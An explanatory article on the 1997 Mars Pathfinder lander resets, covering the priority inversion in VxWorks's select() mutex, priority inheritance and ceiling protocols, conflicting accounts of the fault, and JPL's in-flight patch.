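# The Mars Pathfinder priority inversion bug of 1997

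## What is priority inversion, and how does priority inheritance prevent it?

Mars Pathfinder was a NASA mission, managed by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), that landed on Mars on 4 July 1997 after a seven-month flight. It had a stationary lander and a small rover, Sojourner. According to *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Woehr, 1999), its main aim was to show that landing on Mars and exploring it need not cost much. A single computer controlled the lander. It had a processor of about 22 MHz and used VxWorks, a commercial operating system from Wind River Systems. After the landing, this computer began to restart itself, and each restart delayed the rest of that day's work until the next day. The cause was priority inversion, a fault that can arise when urgent and less urgent programs share both a processor and some data.

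### Tasks, priorities and locks

Pathfinder's computer had many jobs to do and only one processor. Its programmers therefore divided the software into tasks, which are separately scheduled strands of a program, and the operating system, VxWorks, switched the processor between them. The programmer gives each task a priority based on how urgent its work is, and VxWorks runs the highest-priority task that is ready. When a higher-priority task becomes ready, VxWorks interrupts the running task at once, even in the middle of a calculation, and resumes it later from the same place. This interruption is called preemption.

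Preemption causes trouble when two tasks use the same data. Suppose one task is updating a weather record and has stored the new temperature but not yet the new pressure. A second task that preempts it and reads the record gets a temperature and a pressure that never occurred together. The usual protection is a mutex (short for "mutual exclusion"), a lock that only one task can hold at a time. A task takes the lock before using the data and releases it afterwards. Any other task that tries to take the lock in the meantime must wait, whatever its priority. The work a task does while holding the lock is its locked section, or "critical section" in the technical literature.

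A high-priority task must sometimes wait for a low-priority one to release a lock, so that the data stay consistent. The wait is usually harmless because programmers keep locked sections short. It becomes harmful when a medium-priority task, which may not use the lock at all, is ready to run at the same time.

### Three tasks and one lock

Three tasks, L, M and H, have low, medium and high priority. L and H share data protected by a lock, which M does not use. In this illustrative example, L takes the lock at 0 ms and needs it for 3 ms of running time. M becomes ready at 1 ms with 50 ms of work to do. H becomes ready at 2 ms and needs the lock immediately. The right-hand column of the table shows the same events under priority inheritance, which raises L to H's priority while H waits.

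| Time | Without inheritance | With inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | L takes the lock and runs | L takes the lock and runs |
| 1 ms | M preempts L, which still needs the lock for 2 ms | M preempts L, which still needs the lock for 2 ms |
| 2 ms | H preempts M, tries to take the lock and has to wait; M resumes, with 49 ms of work left | H preempts M, tries to take the lock and has to wait; L now has H's priority and resumes |
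| 4 ms | M is still running | L releases the lock and returns to low priority; H takes the lock and runs |
| 51 ms | M finishes; L resumes | |
| 53 ms | L releases the lock; H takes it and runs | |

Without priority inheritance, H waits 51 ms, from 2 ms to 53 ms. L runs for only 2 ms of that time, and M runs for the other 49 ms. M runs before H, though no programmer chose that order, because the operating system compares only tasks that are ready. H is not ready while it waits for the lock. M and L are both ready, and M has a higher priority than L, so M runs.

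The length of the wait therefore depends mostly on M. If M had 500 ms of work instead of 50, H would wait 501 ms. Doubling the locked section from 3 ms to 6 ms would lengthen the wait by only 3 ms, to 54 ms. Any other medium-priority tasks that become ready before L gets its turn add their running time to the wait, so its limit can't be calculated from L and H alone. With inheritance, H waits 2 ms whether M has 50 ms of work or 500.

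Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky (1990) use much the same example, without the numbers, in *Priority Inheritance Protocols*. They call any wait behind a lower-priority task "priority inversion" and an open-ended wait "uncontrolled" priority inversion. They also point out that these long waits can make tasks miss their deadlines even on a lightly loaded processor. Accounts of Pathfinder generally drop the word "uncontrolled".

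One solution is to forbid preemption while a task holds a lock. L would then finish at 3 ms and H would wait only 1 ms. But every other urgent task would also have to wait for L, even if it never uses the shared data, so Sha and colleagues recommend this only for very short locked sections.

### The inheritance rule

Under the rule Sha and colleagues defined, a task runs at its assigned priority unless it holds a lock that keeps higher-priority tasks waiting. While it holds that lock, it runs at the highest priority among the waiting tasks. When it releases the lock, it returns to the priority it had when it took the lock. Inheritance also passes along a chain. If L keeps M waiting for one lock while M keeps H waiting for another, L runs at H's priority. The operating system must make each change of priority in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

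This delays M. In the right-hand column of the table, M waits from 2 ms to 4 ms while L runs, despite L's lower nominal priority. Sha and colleagues call this "push-through blocking" and consider it necessary, because otherwise M would in effect preempt H.

They proved that if *n* lower-priority tasks could hold up a task H through *m* different locks, the number of locked sections H has to wait for is at most the smaller of *n* and *m*. A lower-priority task can hold up H only while it is inside a locked section. Once it leaves that section, H can preempt it, and it can't enter another until H is done, so each of the *n* tasks counts at most once. Only one task can be holding a given lock when H arrives, so each of the *m* locks also counts at most once. With four locks and three lower-priority tasks, H waits for at most three locked sections. In the example above, *n* and *m* are both 1,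 so H never waits longer than L's 3 ms, however busy M is.

The proof assumes a single processor, tasks that do not suspend themselves partway through, and a separate safeguard against deadlock (discussed below). It limits how many locked sections H may have to wait for, but not how long each one lasts, so if a task never released its lock, H would wait forever even with priority inheritance.

The 1990 rule also has a mistake in the step that restores the old priority, which Zhang, Urban and Wu (2012) explain in *Priority Inheritance Protocol Proved Correct*, following an earlier critic. Suppose that L holds two locks and a different high-priority task is waiting for each. When L releases one lock, it drops back to low priority, so M can preempt it, just as it could without inheritance, while the other high-priority task is still waiting. L ought to drop only as far as the highest priority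 among the tasks still waiting for it. Zhang and colleagues corrected the rule in this way and used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify it. They proved that if a task is the most urgent in the system at some moment, only tasks that already held or were waiting for a lock at that moment can delay it afterwards. The mistake does not matter when each task holds one lock at a time, so the bound still holds for the example here.

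In VxWorks, by contrast, a task with a raised priority keeps it until it has released all its mutexes, according to the VxWorks reference manual. This prevents the priority from dropping too early, but the task may keep running at the raised priority after it has released the lock that another task was waiting for. The manual also warns that unbounded inversion is still possible when a task takes one lock while holding another. It describes inheritance as an option that the programmer selects when creating a mutex, and JPL fixed the Pathfinder bug by turning that option on.

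### What inheritance leaves unsolved

Sha and colleagues described two weaknesses that even a correct version of the rule has. One is chained blocking. Suppose H needs lock A and then lock B, and this time M uses a lock too. L has taken A, M has preempted L and taken B, and now H arrives. H has to wait for L to release A and later for M to release B. With more tasks and locks, the chain gets longer, and it can involve locks that H never uses. Torroni, Kiziltan and Faldella (2018), in *Blocking time under basic priority inheritance*, give a case in which the most urgent of four tasks needs a single lock for 1 unit of time. It waits 11 units, through three locked sections of 2, 3 and 6 units, two of them under locks it doesn't need. Such chains make the worst case for a real system hard to work out. Before their paper, they write, the only known method of calculating a limit on the waiting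 time required exponentially growing computation.

The other weakness of priority inheritance is that it does not prevent deadlock, in which tasks wait for each other and none can continue. For example, L holds lock B and is about to take lock A when H preempts it, takes A, and then needs B. Each task now waits for a lock that the other holds. Raising L's priority does not help, because L cannot continue until H releases A. Programmers can prevent deadlock by making every task take its locks in the same fixed order.

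Sha and colleagues addressed both problems with a stricter rule, the priority ceiling protocol. Each lock has a ceiling, the priority of the most urgent task that may use it. A task may take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all the locks that other tasks hold. Otherwise it waits, and the task blocking it inherits its priority. In the deadlock example, both locks have H's priority as their ceiling. When H tries to take A, the lock is free, but L holds B, and H's priority only equals B's ceiling. So H waits until L has taken A, finished its work and released both locks. The protocol prevents deadlock, and a task waits for at most one locked section of a lower-priority task.

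A limit that tight lets engineers check a design in advance. In one of the paper's examples, a task needs 40 units of running time in every 150 and may wait up to 30 units for a less urgent task. A more urgent task needs 40 units in every 100, so it can run twice before time 150. The total is 80 + 40 + 30 = 150 units, so the first task just meets its deadline.

The drawback is that the system sometimes refuses a task a free lock that it could safely have granted. It also has to know beforehand which tasks use which locks. Plain inheritance doesn't need this information, which Torroni and colleagues count as its great advantage, and which makes it easy for an operating system to offer as a simple setting. Zhang and colleagues quote a critic who called inheritance "neither efficient nor reliable" and advised designing systems so that inversion cannot arise; they reply that such designs may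 not always be achievable. For computers with one processor, the theory is mature. Brandenburg (2019), in *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols*, dates good practical solutions to the late 1980s and early 1990s and notes their wide use in industry, while the problem for machines with several processors remains open.

### Who described the problem first

Early reports of the Pathfinder fault credited Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky with discovering priority inversion as well as solving it. Fred Schneider (1998) corrected this on 5 January in *Re: What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, a note to the RISKS forum, an online digest about the dangers of computing. Lampson and Redell (1980) had already described the problem in *Experience with Processes and Monitors in Mesa*, a paper about a programming language developed at Xerox. In their example, three processes run into difficulty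 in the same order as L, M and H above.

Lampson and Redell also proposed a remedy. Each lock carries the priority of the most urgent process that ever uses it, and any process that takes the lock runs at that priority until it releases it. This is closer to a priority ceiling than to priority inheritance, because the priority rises whether or not another process is waiting. In the example, L would run at high priority from the start and finish at 3 ms, so H would wait only 1 ms, but M would be delayed even when H never ran. Lampson and Redell thought that the problem might occur rarely and that strict enforcement of priorities might not be important.

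Schneider judged Lampson and Redell's scheme to be almost, but not exactly, what Sha and colleagues later studied, and noted that it lacked quantitative analysis. He compared Sha and colleagues to Columbus, who reached America after the Vikings but after whom "it stayed discovered". That seems a fair division of the credit, and Sha and colleagues had named Lampson and Redell as the first to discuss the problem. Schneider calls the 1980 paper a reprint of one from a December 1979 conference, but the conference proceedings printed only Lampson and Redell's two-page summary, which does not contain the passage on priorities.

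### The accounts of the Pathfinder fault

The story of the fault spread mainly through two emails written eight days apart. Mike Jones of Microsoft sent the first, *What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), on 7 December 1997. It summarised a talk he had heard that week at the IEEE Real-Time Systems Symposium, in which David Wilner, the chief technical officer of Wind River, explained the fault. The man who had led Pathfinder's flight software team estimated that about 400 people sent him a copy of the email.

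That man was Glenn Reeves of JPL. Reeves (1997) replied on 15 December, in a message under the same title, with a longer and in places different account. He had not attended the talk, but he had briefed Wilner for it from memory because he could not find his notes, and he admitted that "I sure did get it wrong". Jones's report is thus a summary of a talk based on a faulty briefing, and Reeves's own message deserves much more weight on how the lander's software worked. He is a less detached witness on whether the team had used good judgment, since he was, as he told Woehr, "ultimately responsible" for that software. Reeves (1999) retold the story in *Priority Inversion*, an article for the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. Much of the article repeats the 1997 message almost word for word, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

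## Why did the lander's computer keep resetting?

The resets began about a week after the landing. An Associated Press story of 15 July 1997 in The Spokesman-Review, *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, reported that the computer had reset itself early on 14 July, for the second time in just over three days. The first reset was therefore on about 10 or 11 July. The second reset interrupted the transmission of a panoramic picture.

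JPL first told the public that the computer was overloaded. Mary Beth Murrill of JPL said that sending the picture took a lot of processing power, and she compared the problem to what happens to a personal computer "when we ask it to do too many things at once". Controllers planned to schedule the lander's activities one at a time. Two years later Woehr criticized the press for inaccurately reporting that the computer was "trying to do too many things at once", but the phrase seems to have started with JPL. The explanation was also partly right, because the fault occurred only when the processor was busy.

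The total number of resets is uncertain. An undated photo caption, Aviation Week's *Pathfinder Team*, mentions three and says project officials believed they had solved the problem. *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) reports only that the computer rebooted repeatedly in mid-July, and neither Reeves nor Jones gives a number. Communication with the lander also failed on the weekend of 19 and 20 July, but that may have had nothing to do with the resets. *JPL, Pathfinder Experience Communications Glitch Again* in the Los Angeles Times attributes Saturday's failure to a misconfigured antenna on Earth. Sunday's was still unexplained when the newspaper went to press, and the story does not mention a reset.

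### The computer and its 125-millisecond cycle

Reeves gives the fullest description of the lander's electronics. A VME bus, a standard connector for circuit cards, connected the processor to the cards that ran the radio and the camera. Another card linked the processor to the 1553 bus, a data link to devices on the lander and on the cruise stage, which was used during the flight to Mars. The cruise stage devices were thrusters, valves, a sun sensor and a star scanner. The lander devices were accelerometers, a radar altimeter and the weather instrument, ASI/MET (Atmospheric Structure Instrument/Meteorology Package).

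JPL had taken the hardware for the 1553 bus from Cassini, a much larger spacecraft project, and it came with a fixed way of working. The software had to schedule the bus traffic eight times a second, so each cycle lasted 125 ms. Two tasks shared the job. One, bc_sched, set up the traffic for the next cycle, and the other, bc_dist, distributed the data that had come in during the current one. Reeves marks five points in a cycle:

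| Point | Event | What runs next |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | The bus hardware starts the traffic that bc_sched set up in the previous cycle | Other tasks |
| t2 | The bus traffic ends and bc_dist wakes | bc_dist |
| t3 | bc_dist finishes distributing the data | Other tasks |
| t4 | bc_sched wakes | bc_sched, which sets up the next cycle |
| t5 | bc_sched finishes | Other tasks, until the next t1 |

He does not say how long each part lasted, but he says the cycle included some idle time, so the processor had spare capacity on average.

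The lander's bc_sched task had the highest priority of any task except one that belonged to VxWorks. This made sense because the bus hardware started each cycle on time, whether or not the software was ready. The task that controlled entry and landing came next, followed by bc_dist. The tasks for the spacecraft's other functions ranked below these, and the science tasks, which took pictures, compressed them, and handled the weather data, ranked lower still.

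In every cycle, bc_sched and bc_dist each checked that the other had finished its work. If bc_dist was still busy at t4, it had missed a hard deadline, and the software reset the computer.

### Why the weather data took a different route

Most tasks that needed data from the 1553 bus read it from double-buffered shared memory. In double buffering, the program keeps two copies of a block of data. The writer fills one while readers use the other, then the two swap. Readers always see a complete set of values, and the writer doesn't have to wait for them to finish.

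The ASI/MET task was the exception because it received its data as messages through a pipe, a VxWorks queue for passing messages between tasks. Most pipe traffic on the lander was not real-time data. A task could have several queues, for instance one for urgent messages and one for the rest, and it used the VxWorks service select() to wait for messages on all of them at once.

Reeves doesn't explain why the weather data went through a queue. One plausible reason is that double buffering keeps only the latest values. That is enough for steering a spacecraft, which doesn't require old altimeter readings, but a weather record needs every reading in order. A queue holds each reading until the task collects it.

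VxWorks records which tasks are waiting for which queues so that it can wake the right task when a message arrives. It keeps this record in a wait list, which select() protects with a mutex. A task that calls select() needs the mutex to add itself to the list, and a task that writes to a pipe needs it to check whether any task is waiting. The ASI/MET task, one of the lander's least urgent, called select(), and bc_dist, one of its most urgent, wrote to the pipe. The two tasks therefore shared a lock, although neither task's code requested it explicitly.

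### The failure, call by call

Reeves traced the fault through the functions that each task called.

1. The ASI/MET task calls select() to wait for its next message. This calls a second function, pipeIoctl(), which calls a third, selNodeAdd(). The third function has the mutex and calls semGive() to release it.
2. Before semGive() has finished, a medium-priority task preempts the ASI/MET task, which therefore still holds the mutex. Several medium-priority tasks run.
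3. At t2, bc_dist wakes and preempts them. It starts to distribute the new data and calls pipeWrite() to send the latest weather readings to the ASI/MET task.
4. pipeWrite() tries to take the mutex, and bc_dist has to wait.
5. The medium-priority tasks resume. They have higher priority than the ASI/MET task, so it cannot run and release the mutex.
6. At t4, bc_sched wakes and preempts whatever is running. It finds that bc_dist has not finished and declares the error that resets the computer.

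This is the pattern of L, M and H, with the ASI/MET task as L and bc_dist as H. The task that raised the alarm, bc_sched, was not waiting for the mutex. The ASI/MET task was already in the middle of releasing the mutex, so it needed only a very short turn on the processor to let bc_dist continue.

Jones describes the last step differently, saying that a watchdog timer went off after the bus task had not run for some time. Reeves says there was no separate timer, because bc_sched made the check as part of its regular work. The check came at a fixed point in every cycle, so bc_dist had less than 125 ms to get the lock and finish. If the ASI/MET task ran soon enough for bc_dist to finish before t4, the priority inversion caused no error and would have gone unnoticed.

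### Why heavy traffic made a reset more likely

For the fault to occur, a medium-priority task had to preempt the ASI/MET task during the brief time it held the mutex. In the same cycle, medium-priority tasks then had to keep the processor busy almost without a break until t4, because the ASI/MET task could have released the mutex in any gap. There were fewer gaps when the lander was sending pictures to Earth and doing scientific work at the same time, and a medium-priority task was also more likely to interrupt while the ASI/MET task held the mutex. According to Reeves, the fault could appear only when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks had a heavy load. Data rates from the surface were higher than the team had expected, so the lander did more science.

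During the first 30 Martian days, the weather instrument normally ran 51 times a day for three minutes each, according to NASA's *Mars Pathfinder MET Surface Calibrated Data* (1998), which describes the archived measurements. That is about a tenth of the day, though the team also ran some longer sessions. Measurements began on the day of the landing, so the instrument should have completed about 300 sessions by the time of the first reset. A fault that stays hidden for that long fits the double coincidence in Reeves's account.

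By the end of that summer, Lloyd Keith, the JPL engineer responsible for the flight computer and its operating system, had given McHale a rougher version of the same explanation. He said that a small low-priority task could not finish its work when all the high-priority tasks were running at high rates. His description leaves out the lock, and without it, it is hard to see why a delay to a low-priority task should restart the whole computer.

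### What a reset cost

A reset restarted all the lander's hardware and software and cancelled the controllers' remaining commands for that day. According to Reeves, those activities had to wait until the next day. His team had built in a way to resume an interrupted activity after a reset, but did not use it until later in the mission. Losing part of a day mattered because the lander was designed to last only 30 days.

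The accounts disagree about whether the resets destroyed data. Jones wrote that each one caused "losses of data". Reeves wrote that no data already collected were lost, because the software could recover the contents of the computer's memory as long as the power stayed on. Woehr's introduction to the interview with Reeves mentions a "resulting loss of data" but says in the next paragraph that the data survived.

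Reeves is probably right. The Associated Press story also said that no data had been lost, though that information presumably came from JPL as well. The weather archive is a better check, because it lists the measuring sessions that returned nothing. The earliest is number 1330. At 51 sessions a day, the instrument would have reached that number more than three weeks after the landing, well after the resets of 10 or 11 July and 14 July. Every weather session around those two dates therefore returned at least some data. A reset may still have cut a session short or prevented other measurements. Someone waiting for those measurements could fairly call that a loss of data, which may be all Jones meant.

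### Mistakes in later accounts

The computer that reset itself was the lander's, not the rover's. Reeves told Woehr that his team of seven wrote the lander's flight software and that the rover was "entirely separate". Jones's email reached the RISKS forum under the title *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, and many people have since described the fault as a bug in the Mars rover. In the body of the email, however, Jones does not blame the rover and refers only to resets of the Pathfinder spacecraft.

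A second mistake concerns the lock. Jones wrote that the tasks were competing for an "information bus", an area of shared memory for passing information between parts of the spacecraft. In his version, the weather task locked this area to publish its data, and a bus management task then needed the same lock to collect them. But Reeves, who led the team that wrote the software, places the lock inside select() and names each function call that led to it. Jones had the story second-hand, and his "information bus" looks like a blend of two real things, the 1553 bus and the shared memory. He also has the weather data moving in the wrong direction, since bc_dist was delivering them to the weather task, and they did not pass through the shared memory.

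The actual lock was in a part of VxWorks that Wind River had written. The difference between the versions matters because, if the lock had protected memory that JPL's programmers had set up, they would have written the code that took it and could have seen from that code that the two tasks shared it. In August 1997, according to McHale, NASA's experts had "virtually ruled out" the hardware and the operating system and were looking for the cause in JPL's own code. That was a reasonable place to look, but the lock was in VxWorks, which was working as designed, with a setting that did not suit the way JPL's tasks used it.

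The third mistake is about the end of the mission. Woehr's introduction says that communication with Sojourner was lost on 27 September 1997 "as the system began experiencing total resets". The resets had begun more than two months earlier, and McHale's article of 1 September had already reported the problem as solved.

The failure in late September was different from the resets. JPL's *Mars Pathfinder Winds Down After Phenomenal Mission* (1997), a statement issued on 4 November, records that the lander last transmitted data successfully at 3:23 a.m. Pacific time on 27 September. The team picked up a carrier signal from its auxiliary transmitter on 1 and 6 October, so the lander was still working to some extent, but it sent no information about its condition. The engineers thought that the main battery had run down, having predicted in early August that it would fail first. Without the battery,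 the lander would get colder at night, and either the cold or the repeated swings in temperature would eventually disable it. Brian Muirhead, the project manager, thought this was probably what had happened, though JPL acknowledged that the cause might never be known. The lander had by then lasted almost three times its design lifetime.

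## How did JPL find the fault and repair it from Earth?

After the reset of 14 July, JPL controllers decided to run the lander's activities one after another, The Spokesman-Review reported. They had not yet found the fault, but this stopgap happened to help because it gave the ASI/MET task more chances to release the mutex.

This made a reset less likely but still possible. The third reset that Aviation Week mentions may have happened after the schedule changed.

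Gaps also began to appear in the weather record of the Martian day around the time of the first reset, on about sol 7 (a sol is a Martian day of about 24.6 hours, and the landing was on sol 1). In updates to their web page, *The Latest Weather Report from Mars* (1997), the mission's weather scientists said they hoped to close these gaps once the lander had received "a software patch to minimize the risk of a spacecraft reset".

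That wording suggests that JPL was deliberately running the weather instrument less. If so, it was a good precaution, because the software collected data from a device on the 1553 bus only while the device had power. With the weather instrument off, bc_dist had no weather data to send and no reason to wait for the mutex. But this also left gaps in the weather data. The scientists believed that air pressure at the site had reached its lowest point of the year on sol 14, 15 or 16, but they couldn't be sure because of the gaps.

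### Reproducing the reset in the laboratory

Meanwhile, engineers at JPL repeatedly ran the same activities on a duplicate of the lander's system until it reset. Reeves says this took less than 18 hours, or at most about 520,000 cycles at eight cycles a second. In his 1999 article, he says that within the same 18 hours the team also traced the fault to pipes and select(), recognized it as priority inversion and identified the likely fix. The two accounts are compatible, since he wrote in 1997 that the cause was obvious once the reset had occurred in the laboratory.

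Jones adds that the reset finally came early in the morning, when all but one of the engineers had gone home. Reeves neither confirms nor denies this.

The lander's software had already identified the error as bc_dist missing its deadline, but a task can be late because it has too much work, because more urgent tasks are using the processor, or because it is waiting for a lock. To determine the cause, the engineers needed a record of which task had run at each moment and what the others were waiting for.

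They had a tool for this, the trace/log facility. David Cummings, one of JPL's software engineers, had built it to find a bug in an early version of VxWorks for the lander's processor. Lisa Stanley of Wind River then extended it to record what happened in pipes, message queues, select(), the handling of hardware interrupts, and VxWorks's own highest-priority task. (The word "tracehog" in *What really happend on Mars?*, a scanned copy of Reeves's message, is a misreading of "trace/log".)

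The facility started when the computer did and stored its records in ring buffers. A ring buffer is a fixed-size block of memory in which new entries overwrite the oldest ones. It can record indefinitely but holds only the most recent events, so recording has to stop soon after a failure or the evidence is overwritten. JPL's programmers had therefore made bc_sched stop the recording and output the buffers' contents when it found that bc_dist was late. The last entries covered the moments just before the error, including the ASI/MET task's unfinished release of the mutex and bc_dist's attempt to take it.

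The software on Mars contained the same debugging tool, but the engineers could not get its output from there. Reeves says some of the debugging tools produced more information than the lander could send to Earth, and he calls this one's output "voluminous". On sol 12 the lander sent a total of 65 megabits (about 8 megabytes) over its slow radio link, including pictures, scientific measurements and data on its own condition, according to a JPL mission report reprinted in SpaceDaily's *Earth Invades Mars* (1997).

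JPL had deliberately left the debugging tools in the flight software so that it would fly the same program it had tested. The team could therefore run its laboratory tests without changing the software. Adding a recorder at that stage could have altered the timing of the tasks, and the fault depended on a task being interrupted at a particular moment.

### The changed setting

JPL fixed the fault by turning on priority inheritance for the mutex inside select(), so that the ASI/MET task could finish releasing the mutex as soon as bc_dist had to wait for it.

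Wind River, which had written select(), had left a way to adjust it without rewriting its code. A program creates a mutex by calling the VxWorks function semMCreate(), whose "options" parameter determines how the mutex will behave. For the mutexes in select(), VxWorks took the value of this parameter from a global variable, a stored value that any part of a program can read or change. JPL could therefore turn on inheritance by changing that variable. Wind River had not documented it, and Reeves notes that programmers who had not studied the VxWorks source code might not have known it existed.

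The variable affected only mutexes created after the change, so the new value had to be in place before the lander's software set up its pipes. This implies that the computer had to restart after receiving the patch, although Reeves does not describe one.

Reeves sometimes writes "priority inversion" when he means priority inheritance. He calls the setting the "priority inversion option" and writes of turning "the priority inversion on" in the 1999 article and in the copy of his message that Jones forwarded to the RISKS forum. Another copy of the message has "priority inheritance option" at the same point.

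### Four doubts about the change

Reeves lists four reasons for caution about the fix, even though it looked obvious. The first was that JPL wanted to change only the mutex for the pipe between bc_dist and the ASI/MET task, but select() used the same variable for every device. The lander's startup code had no easy way to treat one pipe differently. If JPL changed the variable, every select() mutex created from then on would use priority inheritance.

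That raised a second doubt, because inheritance delays medium-priority tasks and so the change could affect the timing of tasks that had nothing to do with the weather instrument. JPL concluded from analysis and testing that the change did no harm, and tested the system extensively before sending the patch, though Reeves gives no details of these tests. Testing alone could not rule out a problem, since the original fault had also got through JPL's testing. But each delay would last only as long as a task held one of these mutexes, normally a very short time.

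JPL was also concerned that turning on priority inheritance would slow the software, because Wind River had left it off in select() for performance. JPL asked the company to estimate the slowdown, and its engineers concluded that it would be minimal. That is plausible, because most of the time no task is waiting for the lock, so VxWorks has no priority to raise.

The last doubt was whether select() itself would behave differently. Wind River's engineers concluded that it would not, as long as only one task was waiting for any particular file descriptor, the number a program uses to refer to an open channel such as a pipe. Reeves says that Pathfinder's software met this condition, but he does not explain why the number of waiting tasks mattered.

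### How the patch reached the lander

JPL compared the software on board the lander with the corrected version on Earth and transmitted only the differences. Special software on the lander checked what it received and then modified the stored copy. Reeves mentions "a whole bunch of validation" but does not describe the checks. They were important because an error in the stored program might have prevented the computer from starting, and nobody could repair it in person.

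Woehr writes that the lander stored two copies, or images, of its control software, and that controllers could delete and reload either one from Earth. The team always kept one original image intact while patching, so that the computer would still have a clean version to start from.

Rob Manning, the chief engineer of Pathfinder's flight system, supports this description with a story from the day of the landing. He recalls in an article published by NASA (2013) that the team suddenly wondered whether the spacecraft was running the wrong version of its software, since both versions were still on board. The controllers had barely ten minutes to send a restart command, which would take eleven minutes to arrive, and the spacecraft was not set up to report its version number. They did not want to restart the computer minutes before it entered the Martian atmosphere unless they were certain that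 it had the wrong version. Keeping two images protected the lander against a bad patch, but the team had to know which one was running.

Reeves told Woehr that changing software in flight was "standard procedure". He said space projects often cannot finish all their software before launch, so they always build in a way to change it later. JPL therefore already had a way to repair the lander in July.

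### When JPL sent it

The weather scientists initially hoped to resume round-the-clock measurements on the afternoon of sol 15 (Saturday 19 July), after the lander had received the patch. JPL must therefore have been preparing a patch within five days of the 14 July reset. The communication failures that weekend probably delayed it. On Sunday, controllers received only a weak carrier signal and no scientific data, according to mission reports in SpaceDaily. JPL later traced the failures to its ground operations, where staff had to reconfigure equipment and software every day.

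The team most likely uploaded the modified software on 21 July. On 24 July (sol 20), flight director Dave Gruel reported that there had been no more resets since the team sent it three sols earlier, which points to sol 17. Earth was above the lander's horizon that sol from 8:07 p.m. Pacific time on 20 July until 9:45 a.m. on 21 July, which is entirely on 21 July in Universal Time.

This date fits a later entry in *The Latest Weather Report from Mars*, which reports that full coverage resumed at 7 a.m. local time on sol 18, after JPL successfully uploaded the patch. A rover schedule by Welch (1997) lists that time as 08:15 on 22 July, or 1:15 a.m. in California. The same schedule shows that JPL planned no driving or photography for the rover on sol 17. JPL may have left the day free for the patch, but the communication trouble could equally explain it.

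If 21 July is right, the repair came ten or eleven days after the first reset. Three sols without a reset were weak evidence that it had worked, because the lander had run for about a week after landing before its first reset. Better evidence came later, when the lander kept working until late September with the weather instrument back at full coverage, and Jones wrote in December that no more resets had occurred. JPL lost contact again on 2 August and later that month, at first without knowing why, but its reports on those failures do not mention resets.

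### Three versions of the repair

The surviving descriptions of the repair disagree about both what JPL changed and how.

| Source | What JPL changed | How JPL did it |
|---|---|---|
| McHale, 1 September 1997, based on Lloyd Keith of JPL | Raised the priority of one task and adjusted the priorities of others | Not stated |
| Jones, 7 December 1997, based on David Wilner's talk | Changed three variables from FALSE to TRUE to turn on inheritance | Sent a short C program, which an interpreter on the lander ran |
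| Reeves, 15 December 1997 | Changed one global variable to turn on inheritance | Sent the differences between two versions, which software on the lander applied |

Jones and Reeves agree that JPL turned on priority inheritance through a global variable. Their agreement is weak confirmation, since Reeves had briefed Wilner for the talk Jones reported. Jones says JPL made the repair with the VxWorks interpreter, which let programmers type in C commands and run them at once. Reeves replies that the team did not use the interpreter for this, although it was available on the lander and proved very useful throughout the mission.

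Reeves is more likely to be right, partly because his account is first-hand. A program that changed the variable while the lander was running would not have affected the existing mutex, and the next restart would probably have brought back the old value from the stored software. Changing the stored copy avoids both problems. The story of the C program may have started with Reeves's faulty briefing of Wilner, but Reeves does not say which details he got wrong.

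It is unclear how many variables JPL changed. Jones says it changed three, including two for other mutexes that could have caused the same problem. Reeves mentions only the one for select(), but he also says that Wind River supplied such variables for many of its services, so JPL could have changed two more.

Keith, who was in charge of the flight computer, gave the earliest account, but taken literally it describes a different repair. If JPL had permanently given the ASI/MET task a higher priority than the medium-priority tasks, those tasks could not have preempted it while it held the mutex. That would have prevented this fault, but it would also have permanently put weather data ahead of more urgent work.

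McHale more likely simplified what Keith told him. Priority inheritance does temporarily raise the priority of the task in question. The "other tasking" in McHale's article could be the other tasks that used select(), which could now inherit priorities too. Woehr made a similar slip in 1999, describing the fix as a change to the "default priority" for creating the mutexes, even though his article appeared alongside Reeves's own explanation. JPL may also have reassigned some priorities in the same patch, but Reeves mentions no such change. He sent his 1997 message at most five months after the work, to members of his team, including Cummings, and to engineers at Wind River. They could have corrected him before he published the same account in 1999.

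## Why did testing miss the fault, and why is the case still taught?

The fault occurred only when weather collection coincided with a heavy medium-priority load, and JPL's tests before launch never made that load as heavy as it became on Mars. In *What really happened on Mars?*, Reeves writes that the team tested only up to the "best case" it could foresee for data rates and scientific work, and neither expected nor tested the "better than we could have ever imagined" case.

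Lloyd Keith gave McHale a different explanation, saying that JPL had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once. Even at a high enough rate, testing a single task cannot produce priority inversion, because it arises between tasks. But some tests must have run the tasks together, because the team saw the fault before the landing.

Even a test with the right load could easily have missed the fault. Glück and Holzmann (2002), in *Using SPIN Model Checking for Flight Software Verification*, give two reasons why testing works badly on software with many tasks. Testers cannot control the order in which the tasks interrupt one another, so repeating a test doesn't guarantee the same sequence of events. After a failure, they may also be unable to reconstruct what happened. In July 1997 JPL's engineers knew which activities had preceded the resets, but they still had to repeat them for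 up to 18 hours to reproduce the failure.

### The resets before the landing

Accounts disagree about how JPL treated the resets that occurred before the flight. According to Jones, Wilner said in his talk that there had been one or two in months of testing. The engineers couldn't reproduce or explain them. In what Jones calls a "very human-nature response of denial", they decided that the resets probably didn't matter and that a hardware glitch had probably caused them.

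Reeves agrees that the team saw the problem and could not reproduce it, but he says nobody forgot it or considered it unimportant. The team put the entry and landing software first and ran out of time. He doesn't say whether anyone blamed the hardware. He places the problem "before landing", while Jones places it in tests before the flight, so at least one of these resets may have happened during the seven-month journey.

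The two versions differ less than they seem to. In both, engineers set aside a rare, unexplained reset to work on the landing, which Jones thought "entirely understandable", since a failed landing would have ended the mission. The versions still disagree about the engineers' attitude, but Jones's account of it is third-hand, and Reeves was defending his own team.

Neither account explains why the trace/log facility did not help the engineers solve the problem earlier. By July 1997 the software was set up to save a record when bc_dist missed its deadline. If it was already set up this way when the fault first appeared in the laboratory, the engineers should have had the evidence they needed. Perhaps they added this feature later, or perhaps nobody kept the record.

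Reeves concludes, "We had our priorities right," and points to how well the lander could recover. The team had tested the lander's ability to get through several resets while descending through the Martian atmosphere. The software could also recover from errors that radiation caused in the memory or processor. If the radio receiver had broken at landing, the lander would have carried out a 60-day mission by itself, including deploying the rover.

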